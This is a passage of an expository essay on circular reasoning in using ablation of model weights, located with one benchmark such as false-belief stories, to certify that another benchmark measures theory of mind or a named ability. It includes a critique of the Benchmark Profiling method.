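# Circular validation when one benchmark both locates model components and certifies what they do

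## How model components are located and how benchmarks are validated

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists have used false-belief stories to test children for it since the 1980s, and researchers now use the same kind of story to test large language models, the neural networks that underlie chatbots. In one such story, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise, and while he is out his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet. When James comes back and wants his keys, where will he look? The right answer is the drawer, because he doesn't know Linda moved them. Someone who kept track of where the keys were but not of what James believed would answer "the cabinet", so psychologists take the right answer as a sign of theory of mind. Control versions change a detail so that the right answer becomes the cabinet, for instance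 by letting James watch the move.

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used stories like this one to search fifteen open models for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most to the answers. In most of the models, disabling at most five weights in every hundred thousand was enough to lower the scores. The researchers called these weights "ToM-sensitive".

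Suppose another team builds a second benchmark of social reasoning and wants to show that it also measures theory of mind. The team disables the weights from the first study and cites the resulting drop in scores on the new benchmark as evidence. But those weights are called theory-of-mind weights only because researchers already accepted false-belief stories as a measure of theory of mind. If the team relies on that name, it may be assuming that tests of this sort measure theory of mind, which is what it set out to show.

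The second team is hypothetical, but Wu and colleagues come close to defending another benchmark this way. Disabling the weights also lowered most models' scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues described the subjects with the largest drops, such as business ethics and moral scenarios, as related to theory of mind.

The *capacity* is the ability that a benchmark is supposed to measure, here theory of mind. The *locating test* is the test whose results were used to pick out the weights, here the false-belief stories. The *target benchmark* is the one that the second team wants to support by pointing to those weights. *ToMBench* (2024), which has questions for eight tasks from psychology, including hints, social blunders and false belief, could serve as one. A *role label* is the name that researchers give to a part of a model based on what they think it does.

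Role labels vary in strength. Calling weights "ToM-sensitive" claims fairly little, only that changing them changes theory-of-mind scores. Zhang, a co-author, made a much larger claim about the same weights when a journal published the study in August 2025. Stevens Institute of Technology quoted Zhang as saying that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs".

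### Components and ablation

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, determine what each layer does to the numbers it receives. A unit, or neuron, is one position in the list of numbers that a layer outputs, and its activation is its value there, which varies with the text. An attention head is a larger part of a layer. For each token, it computes how much to draw on each earlier token and brings in information from those tokens accordingly. A *component* is any part of this kind that a researcher can single out and alter, whether one weight, one unit, one head or a set of thousands.

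*Ablation* means disabling a component and measuring what changes. Nobody cuts anything out. Wu and colleagues overwrote each chosen weight with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, worked with units and set their activations to zero. The effect is then a subtraction:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{ablated}}$$

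$\Delta$ is hard to interpret by itself, because damage anywhere in the model might lower the score. Researchers therefore also ablate a control set of the same size. Wu and colleagues chose control weights at random and saw virtually no effect, while Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the units that responded least to the difference they were looking for. If ablating the chosen component lowers the score more than ablating the control, the component contributes something to the answers. This comparison doesn't establish what it contributes, and the role label is one hypothesis about that.

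### Three ways of ranking components

In a model with eight billion weights, ablating one weight at a time would take eight billion test runs. Researchers therefore give every component a score that is quick to compute, then ablate the highest-scoring components. Three kinds of score are common.

Wu and colleagues ranked weights by gradient. A model's loss on a story is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one nudges a weight. For weight $\theta_i$ and $n$ stories with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the score is the average squared gradient:

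$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A weight's score is zero if small changes to it never affect the probability of "drawer" or "cabinet". The gradients are squared before averaging because, in a trained model, they would otherwise average to almost zero across examples. The average of the squares approximates how sharply the loss would rise if the weight moved away from its trained value.

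A high score does not separate theory of mind from the other abilities that a story requires. When Wu and colleagues ablated the top-ranked weights, the models became worse at predicting text in general. They then ranked the weights again on ordinary web text and removed any that were important there too. They also tried sets of different sizes and reported the size that lowered the theory-of-mind score most, a choice that favours large drops.

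With that procedure, the average score of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 6.1 to 7.5. The average covers eight types of story, only two of which are false-belief stories. The other six are controls, which are needed because a model that always named the old hiding place would otherwise look competent. But the average can hide improvement on false-belief stories. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the average fell by nine points while accuracy on one of the two false-belief types rose from 87.5% to 96.0%. The ablated models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, a task that does not appear to involve reasoning about other minds. In Jamba, a model that handles word order differently from the other fourteen, no choice of weights lowered the theory-of-mind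 score.

To rank units by activation contrast, researchers write one set of items that need the capacity and a matched set that do not, then look for units that respond differently to the two. This pair of sets is called a *localizer*, a design that comes from brain imaging. In one target item that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the model must complete a sentence about where Tom will look first. In a control item, a transit agency changes a bus's departure time after printing the schedule, and the model must say what the old schedule shows. Both items involve something out of date, but it is a belief only in the target item.

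For each unit $i$ they recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and compared the two sets with a *t*-test. With means $\bar a$, variances $s^2$ and item counts $n$ for target ($T$) and control ($C$) items, the statistic in its unpaired form is

$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_{i,T} - \bar a_{i,C}}{\sqrt{s_{i,T}^2/n_T + s_{i,C}^2/n_C}}$$

A unit that averages 2.0 on belief stories and 0.5 on schedules, with little spread, ranks high, while a unit with equal averages on both scores zero, however active it is. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the units with a significant difference, up to 1% of the model's units.

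Unlike the gradient, this score can pick out a unit that responds differently to beliefs and schedules but has no influence on the answer. The contrast therefore establishes a correlation, and the ablation has to establish a causal effect. Which units the score selects also depends on the stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues built four suites of items, about false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility, all modelled on material that had worked in brain imaging. The items about communicative intentions picked out units mostly in the last layers, while the false-belief items picked out units in the middle and late layers. All of these units would qualify for the label "theory-of-mind network". Tsvilodub and colleagues say that their results depend on whether their datasets capture the right concepts.

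The remaining kind of ranking uses a behavioural score, which counts how often a component does some particular thing. It suits attention heads, because one can observe where a head attends. Suppose a long document contains the code 7419 and the prompt asks for it. Each time the model writes a digit, the researcher checks whether the head's strongest attention rests on that same digit in the document:

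$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{digits copied while the head attends to them}}{\text{digits copied}}$$

A head that copies three of the four digits scores 0.75. Researchers call heads with high scores retrieval heads. This label stays close to the observation because the score counts copying. Nothing comparable exists for theory of mind, because researchers can't observe a head attributing a belief to James as they can observe it attending to a digit.

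*MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, found that two kinds did best at locating circuits, which are connected sets of components that carry out a task. One kind estimates each component's effect on the output, and the other directly optimises which components to select. A method succeeds on *MIB* by finding the components that a given task depends on, which does not show whether the task measures the capacity it is named after.

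### What makes a benchmark valid

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the task and the metric, but it takes an argument to show that they represent the phenomenon. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure.

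Strictly, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, adopts this view from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. A score of 90% on false-belief stories is excellent evidence that a model can complete such stories. The claim that it is also evidence of theory of mind needs its own support, and support established with children does not automatically carry over to language models.

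Some of the support for a benchmark comes from other tests. *Convergent evidence* is agreement with tests of the same or a closely related capacity, and *discriminant evidence* is the absence of agreement with tests of different capacities. A benchmark needs both. If models that do well on false-belief stories also do well on questions about hints, that is encouraging, but much less so if they do equally well on spelling. Across 48 models, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatics (understanding irony, implication and the like) at $r = 0.68$, and predicted it better than scores on two general language tests did. This is a reasonable start, though two language tests are a weak control when larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

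Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, identified 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts review them. Of the 445, 78.2% defined the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard under which it could be enough for authors to suggest that their design better captured what users want. In 35.2%, authors compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the closest thing in the review to convergent evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so these figures describe academic practice up to that point.

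Social reasoning benchmarks are hard to validate. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue that many evaluations in this area never specify a theory of the capability, so nobody can check whether success on the task shows competence. Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the capability. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes an older result in which GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief item fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out* reports that social-reasoning benchmarks were highly sensitive to phrasing even after its authors had cleaned the items. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that trickier items, an obvious remedy, may test general reasoning instead.

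All this is a reason to ask how a model arrives at its answers. Psychologists call evidence about this *response-process evidence*. Lin's review lists it among five sources of support for a test, along with the test's content, the internal structure of the responses, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. The review illustrates why it matters with a test of recognising social blunders. LLaMA2-70B outscored both humans and GPT-4 on this test, although it did poorly on most other theory-of-mind tests. It had a fixed tendency to answer that the character did not know, which happened to be correct. When researchers added stories in which the character probably did know, it kept giving the same answer.

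Changing the questions exposed that shortcut without examining the model's internals. Often no such change is available, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* justifies studying internals on the grounds that behavioural tests do not reveal how a model represents what a character believes. Ablation can then help validate a benchmark, though its role in validation is not settled. The kinds of validity that Bean and colleagues set out do not include response processes. Lin's workflow puts ablation in a separate category, "mechanistic/intervention evidence", and requires it only of researchers who claim that a model works the way a human mind does.

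Ablation evidence would appeal to someone defending a benchmark. On one account that Lin's review discusses, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it cause changes in the score. Researchers can seldom change an attribute directly in children, but ablation seems to let them do so in a language model by disabling a component, provided that the component really carries the attribute named in its role label.

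## The argument from one test to another, premise by premise

A team that wants to defend a benchmark by ablation needs an argument of roughly this form. Let A be the locating test (here, the false-belief stories), B the target benchmark, C the component that researchers found with A, and T the capacity (here, theory of mind).

1. Test A requires capacity T.
2. Ablating C lowers scores on A, so C carries T.
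3. Ablating C lowers scores on B.
4. Therefore B measures T.

The experiments reported in two of these lines establish only that A and B both depend on C, though they make the whole argument look like an empirical result. T comes in only through line 1 and the word "so" in line 2, neither of which is an observation.

### What the locating test requires

Line 1 assumes about A what the team is trying to show about B. This need not defeat the argument, because if A has strong support of its own, some of it might carry over to B. The best defence of the argument starts from that possibility. But the support has to be of a kind that B lacks. If the team trusts A because its stories seem, on reading, to require working out what James believes, it could have judged the questions in B by reading them too, without running the ablation.

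What a test requires also depends on who takes it. A four-year-old who hears about James and his keys may be able to answer "the drawer" only by working out what James believes, but a language model may have other ways. In Wu and colleagues' example, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside. The model must then complete one sentence in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and another in which she phones a friend to say what she has found. It could get both right by following the rule "after a word like *see*, name the contents; otherwise name the label", which doesn't involve Sam's beliefs.

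The control stories are meant to catch rules like this one. In one type, Sam already knows what is in the bag, so the rule would wrongly give "chocolate" for the phone call. But a longer rule could handle that case too, and each control excludes only the shortcuts that fail on it. This objection doesn't assume that a real model follows such a rule. The claim that A requires T is about a particular model, so it needs evidence about that model.

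Plenty of general evidence shows that models can score highly in other ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) collects examples of models memorising benchmark questions from their training data, and of scores shifting drastically when a question is paraphrased or the names in an arithmetic problem are changed. None of these examples concerns false-belief stories, but they make it unwise to grant line 1 just because psychologists have long used such stories with children.

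### From a lower score to a role label

Even if line 1 is true and A does require T, line 2 doesn't follow. A petrol car needs fuel and won't run without spark plugs, but the spark plugs don't hold the fuel. In the same way, A may need both T and C without C having anything to do with T. To answer a false-belief story, a model has to read English, keep two people and two places apart, remember the order of events and give the answer in the expected form. Damage to any of these abilities would lower the score.

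Wu and colleagues' own explanation of their weights illustrates the problem, because it is mostly about word position. When an attention head decides how much to draw on an earlier token, it compares two lists of numbers: a query $q$, computed from the current token, and a key $k$, computed from the earlier one. Attention grows with their inner product,

$$q \cdot k = |q|\,|k|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. All but one of the fifteen models encode position by rotating parts of $q$ and $k$ through angles that depend on where each token stands, so the comparison reflects how far apart the tokens are. Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly, and activations tend to be largest in the slow ones. According to Wu and colleagues, the ToM-sensitive weights feed the parts where activations are largest.

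They then traced the effect of ablating those weights. In most heads, the first token of a text normally receives a large share of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. The ablation turned that token's key closer to a right angle with the queries, which moved their inner product toward zero, so attention shifted from the first token to places where it didn't belong. Wu and colleagues conclude that this damages the model's understanding of language and, through that, its theory of mind.

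If this account is right, "theory-of-mind parameters" would be a misleading name. The weights would help the model keep track of where words are, which it needs to do for most texts, including false-belief stories. This account would also explain why the ablated models became worse at repeating a passage, even though Wu and colleagues had tried to exclude weights with general effects.

Jamba, the model without this way of encoding position, is also ambiguous evidence. Its theory-of-mind score rose after ablation. Wu and colleagues infer that Jamba has theory of mind but stores and processes it differently. A simpler reading is that the weights in the other models serve the position encoding, so a search for their counterparts in Jamba finds nothing. This reading requires no assumption about whether either kind of model has theory of mind or where it is stored.

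Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list a general form of the missing premise among the assumptions behind causal claims about components. They call it "metric sufficiency", meaning that the behavioural score has to reflect the property the researcher cares about. An ablation effect shows what changed, but explaining why the change identifies a particular mechanism requires this further assumption. One of their cases comes from Makelov and colleagues, who altered a model's activations along a direction that seemed to encode a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Altering them along a perpendicular direction produced the same change, so the effect was not specific to the feature's direction.

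Lin and Liu also audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. They chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the audit provides examples but can't be used to estimate how common the omission is. A larger audit of thirty papers found no such section either, but this adds little because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't be expected to include one.

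Line 3 is the least troublesome premise. With a suitable control, a team can establish that ablating C lowers B. But if C does several jobs, ablating it may lower A by disrupting one and B by disrupting another. Lines 2 and 3 cannot show even that B *needs* T unless C carries T and nothing else that B depends on, and the drops in A and B after ablating C cannot establish that.

### Needing a capacity and measuring it

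Even if C carries T and only T, and ablating C lowers the score on B, the team has shown only that B requires T. Its conclusion, that B measures T, does not follow. For example, every written test requires reading, so marks on a physics exam would collapse if the candidates lost the ability to read, but no one uses those marks to measure reading ability.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They add that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, instead of its relations to other attributes. Someone who defends a benchmark by ablation can fairly claim to be following that advice.

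The difficulty lies in the word "variations". Suppose a model gets a question right when it both reads the question correctly and knows the physics. With $r$ for the share of questions it reads correctly and $k$ for the share of those where it knows the physics, and leaving guesses aside,

$$\text{score} = r \times k$$

Three models all have $r = 0.98$, but their values of $k$ are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they score 49%, 69% and 88%. Ablating the ability to read reduces all three scores to zero, and no other ablation could cause a larger drop. But the models read equally well, so the differences between their scores come entirely from how well they do physics.

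Now suppose $r$ is theory of mind, $k$ is knowledge of business law, and the test is called a benchmark of social reasoning. Ablating theory of mind would ruin the scores, even though the test ranks models by their knowledge of business law. A buyer who picked the top model for its social understanding would get the one with the most knowledge of business law.

The team might reply that ablation *is* a variation in the attribute. The experimenters changed T and the scores changed as a result, which seems to satisfy the definition. Taken literally, the definition does support them, but it also makes the physics exam a valid test of reading. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, makes the general point in terms of signals. A test counts as valid if any signal from the attribute reaches the score, however much noise or interference from other attributes reaches it too. A test can therefore be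 valid but useless for measuring, and Newton notes that Borsboom and colleagues are quite happy with this consequence.

So the definition separates needing T from measuring T only if "variations" means the actual differences among the models people want to compare. That is the natural reading for a benchmark, since people mostly use benchmarks to compare models. An ablation doesn't reveal those differences. It compares a model that has T with the same model after losing T, which doesn't show whether a model with somewhat more T would score somewhat higher on B.

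If we compare many models instead, scores on two benchmarks may correlate because larger models do better on both. Kearns studied results from a public leaderboard and found that the "capabilities" standard statistical methods extract from such scores are often proxies for the number of parameters. Ablation avoids this problem because the intact and damaged models are the same size. Ablation is better evidence than a correlation that performance on B depends on something, but worse evidence that differences in B scores reflect differences in that thing.

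The definition also requires that the attribute exist. Anyone arguing for a test's validity must then show that the attribute exists and causes the scores, which Newton counts among the definition's drawbacks. In the argument from A to B, the only evidence that T exists in the model is the label on C, which came from A.

### Choosing and testing on the same items

People might call several different faults in this kind of reasoning "circular". They need different remedies, and the best known is statistical.

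Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 components one at a time and keeps the one that lowers A the most. Suppose also that none of them has any effect, and that each measured drop is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Some errors will be large by luck, and the researcher has chosen the largest. The chance that a single error stays below $x$ is $\Phi(x)$, the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 stay below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{1000}$, and

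$$\Phi(x)^{1000} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{when} \quad x \approx 3.2$$

The winning component will therefore appear to matter by about 3.2 points. For a single component, a drop that large would arise by chance about seven times in ten thousand, so it would pass the usual significance tests. The expected drop on new items is zero, because the luck doesn't carry over. With a million components to choose from, the winner would appear to matter by about 4.8 points.

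In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this double dipping, which means using the same data both to select something and to analyse it. They demonstrated it on brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. First they used all the data to pick out the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

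They repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected voxels using only data excluded from the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the kind of judgement, but for the kind of object it fell to about 75% and remained significant. Only one of the two original findings was real, and the first analysis could not show which.

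Splitting the data into halves did not help, because the researchers had used both halves to select the voxels. An ablation study can repeat this mistake. If researchers rank components on all their stories and then measure the drop in performance on a "test" portion of those stories, that portion has already influenced the ranking.

Selection distorts real effects as well. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in two conditions, then chose voxels by contrasting one of those conditions with a third. The region seemed more active in the condition used for selection, and the difference was significant in 20 of 100 runs, where a sound test would give about five. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this fault. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all 57 were wrong in their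 main claims, since the distortion is often small and the claim may rest on other results.

Wu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because they located weights with one set of stories and measured the damage with another. But they reported only the most damaging of the settings they tried. If they compared settings on the test stories, chance would have inflated the reported damage, though probably only modestly. With the same error of 1 point, the most damaging of ten settings with no real effect would appear to lower the score by about 1.5 points, whereas Llama 3 8B lost nearly 13.

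### Testing a benchmark with its own component

Now suppose A and B are the same benchmark, ToMBench. Researchers find the component that most affects ToMBench scores, ablate it, and observe that the scores fall. This result is worthless as evidence that ToMBench measures theory of mind, even if the effect is large and recurs on new questions. The researchers chose the component because ablating it lowers this score, and they would have found one just as easily if ToMBench measured vocabulary.

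Unlike in double dipping, where the danger is that the effect isn't real, the effect here may be real, but it would have appeared whatever the benchmark measured. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and of knowledge, and warns that the second kind can be just as hard to notice.

Circularity is harder to notice when the two tests overlap only in part. False belief, for example, is one of the eight tasks in ToMBench. Suppose a team locates weights using false-belief stories from outside ToMBench, and ablating those weights lowers ToMBench's false-belief score by 16 points but leaves the other seven scores unchanged. If the tasks count equally, the average falls by 2 points. The team could report that the weights affect a broad benchmark of social reasoning, when they affect only the task that repeats the locating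 test. Reporting each task separately would show that the whole drop came from false belief.

### A label that rests on one test

Suppose the team avoids both faults. A and B share no questions or tasks, and the drop on B is large and appears again on fresh items. The team writes that B depends on "theory-of-mind parameters". The fresh items can show that C really affects B, but they can't show whether that name is accurate, because it still rests entirely on A.

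One way to detect an inherited label is to replace it with a description of how researchers found the component. "B depends on theory-of-mind parameters" becomes "B depends on weights that matter for short stories about moved objects and mislabelled containers". The reworded claim is still a finding that may interest readers, but it no longer sounds like evidence about theory of mind.

Wu and colleagues use the same ablation results on MMLU to support two interpretations of the ablated weights. They introduce MMLU as a measure of language understanding and take the drop in its scores as evidence that ablation harms this general ability. They also describe the subjects whose scores fell most, such as business ethics, as related to theory of mind, which treats the weights as social. If the largest drops had been in law or history, someone could have argued that those subjects call for theory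 of mind too, since both often involve people with mistaken beliefs. For the results to support the second interpretation, Wu and colleagues would have needed to say beforehand which subjects they regarded as social.

Over several papers, an inherited label can become circular. One group finds C using B and calls C a theory-of-mind component because B is a theory-of-mind benchmark. Another group defends B against critics by pointing out that performance on it depends on a known theory-of-mind component. Both papers accurately cite real experiments, but the labels on B and C are being used to justify each other. If everyone had called B a test of "story bookkeeping" from the start, the same numbers would have been used to label C a bookkeeping component and then to confirm that B measures bookkeeping.

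The circularity can also involve two benchmarks. One group names component C based on benchmark A, and another uses C to validate benchmark B. A third group then reports that C affects both A and B, "two validated measures of theory of mind", and treats the agreement as new support for C's name. This counts A's reputation twice, because B's validation already relied on A.

### How far a drop on B should shift belief

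We can still learn something from the experiment on B, and a small calculation shows how much. It compares three hypotheses. Under $H_1$, A and B both need theory of mind. Under $H_2$, both rely on the same shortcut, such as matching phrases like "doesn't look inside". Under $H_3$, A needs theory of mind and B does not. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance that B falls | Product | Belief after |
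|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$: both need T | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.486 |
| $H_2$: both rest on one shortcut | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.486 |
| $H_3$: A needs T, B does not | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.027 |

The chance of a drop is high under $H_1$ and $H_2$ because in both cases C carries something that B depends on. It isn't zero under $H_3$, since C might do some other job that B needs. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the chance of the observed result and divides by the sum of the products, here 0.74:

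$$P(H_1 \mid \text{B falls}) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.36 + 0.02} \approx 0.486$$

The drop nearly eliminates $H_3$. It also raises the probability of $H_1$ from 0.4 to 0.486, so the team could truthfully write that its result supports the claim that B needs theory of mind. But $H_2$ has risen by exactly as much. Between those two,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{B falls})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{B falls})} = \frac{0.9}{0.9} \times \frac{0.4}{0.4} = 1$$

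which is where the odds stood before. Someone who began by thinking $H_1$ three times as likely as $H_2$ would end by thinking the same.

If B's score had not fallen, the probabilities in the table would have been 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and belief in $H_3$ would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.69. So ablation does test whether A and B depend on something in common. Even with that result, the team should hesitate before rejecting B, because the table omits the possibility that B needs theory of mind and A is the test with the shortcut. In that case too, one would expect ablating C to leave B's score unchanged.

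Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help. If the team ablates C and scores fall on ten more story-based tests, but each drop is as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_2$, the odds between the two hypotheses don't change. To change them, the team needs a task on which theory of mind and the shortcut predict different results, which is the purpose of an independent probe task.

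## Benchmark Profiling: judging benchmarks by removing ability-labelled weights

Most papers that argue from one test to another do so in a supporting remark. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a general method and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks to find out whether they measure what their names suggest. They labelled sets of weights with abilities such as "quantitative reasoning", removed one set at a time, and took the drop in a benchmark's score as a measure of how much the benchmark depends on that ability. They concluded that names like "math" and "logic" leave out much of what the scores reflect.

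### From an ability to a score

Kim and colleagues drew up ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a standard account of human intelligence. The ten include deductive reasoning, temporal reasoning and long-term knowledge, but not theory of mind. For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, which serve as the locating tests. In the sample question for quantitative reasoning, Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 to Bob and buys 3 more, and the tested model must say how many she has now.

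They then ranked the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, separately for each ability $a$. With $L_a$ for the loss on that ability's questions, the importance of weight $\theta_j$ is

$$I_j^a = \left|\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_j}\cdot\theta_j\right|$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by its whole value, so multiplying the gradient by that value approximates the change in loss that removal would cause. The score uses the absolute value of this product, so a weight whose removal would improve the answers ranks as high as one whose removal would harm them by the same amount.

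The ranking covered only the weights in the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, and left out the attention heads. Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero, which gave them ten damaged models, one per ability. They ran the intact model and all ten damaged ones on every benchmark and computed an Ability Impact Score:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{chance}}}$$

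Chance is 0.25 for four-option questions and 0 where the model writes its own answer. A score of 1 means the ablation reduced the model to chance, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative score means the model did better without the weights.

### What the profiles looked like

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, removing the long-term knowledge weights did the most damage, with a score of 0.091. Quantitative reasoning scored 0.060, tied with spatial reasoning and behind five other abilities. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning about short passages, removing the temporal or commonsense weights did the most damage (0.033 each), while deductive reasoning scored 0.019. On MBPP, a set of basic Python programming tasks, all ten ablations scored between 0.092 and 0.132, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that programming needs a broad range of skills. No ablation had much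 effect on WinoGrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, and the highest score was 0.034, for inductive reasoning.

Six of the ten benchmarks have a name or a usual description that points to one of the ten abilities. For these, one can check where the expected ability came among the ten:

| Benchmark | Expected ability | Score | Rank of ten | Highest-scoring ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
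| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | joint 6th | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5th | Temporal, commonsense (0.033) |
| Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2nd | Quantitative reasoning (0.069) |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | joint last | Inductive reasoning (0.064) |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | 0.034 | joint 4th | Inductive reasoning (0.041) |
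| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 4th | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |

Random ranks would average 5.5, and these average 5.25 if tied abilities share the ranks between them. Six benchmarks and some pairings made by hand are limited evidence, but the ability label on a set of weights seems to do little to predict which benchmark will suffer when those weights are removed. The benchmarks may be mislabelled, as Kim and colleagues think, or the weights may be.

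Five of the hundred scores were negative, three on LogiQA and two on WinoGrande. Kim and colleagues suggest that some abilities distract the model. In LogiQA, outside knowledge might lead it to a plausible answer that doesn't follow from the passage. They put the gains from removing such abilities at one to two percentage points, but their scores imply less. The most negative LogiQA score is −0.0098, and accuracy there can't exceed chance by more than 75 points, so the gain was at most 0.74 points. On WinoGrande it was at most 0.08 points, or one question in 1,250. These are also the two benchmarks with the smallest average scores, where random error would most easily push a result below zero. Kim and colleagues published the scores without margins of error, so there is little reason to attribute the negative ones to anything but chance.

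Kim and colleagues repeated the profiling on two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each benchmark, they rescaled each model's ten scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed the Jensen–Shannon similarity between each pair of models' profiles, which is 1 if the profiles have the same shape and 0 if they have nothing in common. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Kim and colleagues point out that all were above 0.5 and conclude that the models broadly agree.

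But unrelated profiles would average more than 0.5. If we fill two profiles with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, rescale them in the same way and apply the published formula with base-2 logarithms, the average similarity is more than 0.7. On that comparison, a mean of 0.64 isn't evidence of agreement. Even if the profiles did agree closely, the cause could be a fault in the locating questions, since all three models had the same ones.

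### The same weights on a maths test and a trivia test

Kim and colleagues give raw accuracies for a few cases, which make it possible to follow one set of weights across two very different benchmarks. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 0.773 to 0.7422. On NQ-Open, a trivia benchmark where the model writes short factual answers, it fell from 0.1789 to 0.1357. Chance is 0 for both, so

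$$\text{AIS}_{\text{GSM8K}}=\frac{0.773-0.7422}{0.773}\approx 0.04 \qquad \text{AIS}_{\text{NQ-Open}}=\frac{0.1789-0.1357}{0.1789}\approx 0.24$$

By this measure, trivia depends on quantitative reasoning six times as much as maths problems do. Part of the gap comes from the division, which makes each point lost on trivia count more than four times as much as a point lost on maths, because the model answered so few trivia questions correctly to begin with. But trivia also lost more in raw points, 4.3 compared with 3.1 for maths.

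The full table of scores in the same paper gives different figures, 0.060 for GSM8K and 0.070 for NQ-Open, and Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference. Taking chance on GSM8K to be 0.25 instead of 0 would give 0.059, close to the table's figure, but no possible chance level would turn the NQ-Open drop into 0.070. The table's figures reduce the ratio from 6 to about 1.2, which is less absurd but would still mean that trivia needs quantitative reasoning slightly more than maths problems do.

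The low score on GSM8K could mean that the benchmark needs little quantitative reasoning, because the model solves its problems largely by careful reading or by recalling similar ones. It could also mean that the weights labelled as quantitative reasoning don't serve that ability, or hold only a small part of what the model uses for it. Kim and colleagues adopt the first interpretation and report that quantitative reasoning plays only a moderate part in GSM8K.

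A rough model shows why the experiment can't decide between them. Let $h$ be the share of the ability that the ablation destroys, $d_b$ the share of above-chance performance on benchmark $b$ that depends on the ability, and $c_b$ the damage to $b$ through anything else the weights do. Then

$$\text{AIS}_b \approx h\,d_b + c_b$$

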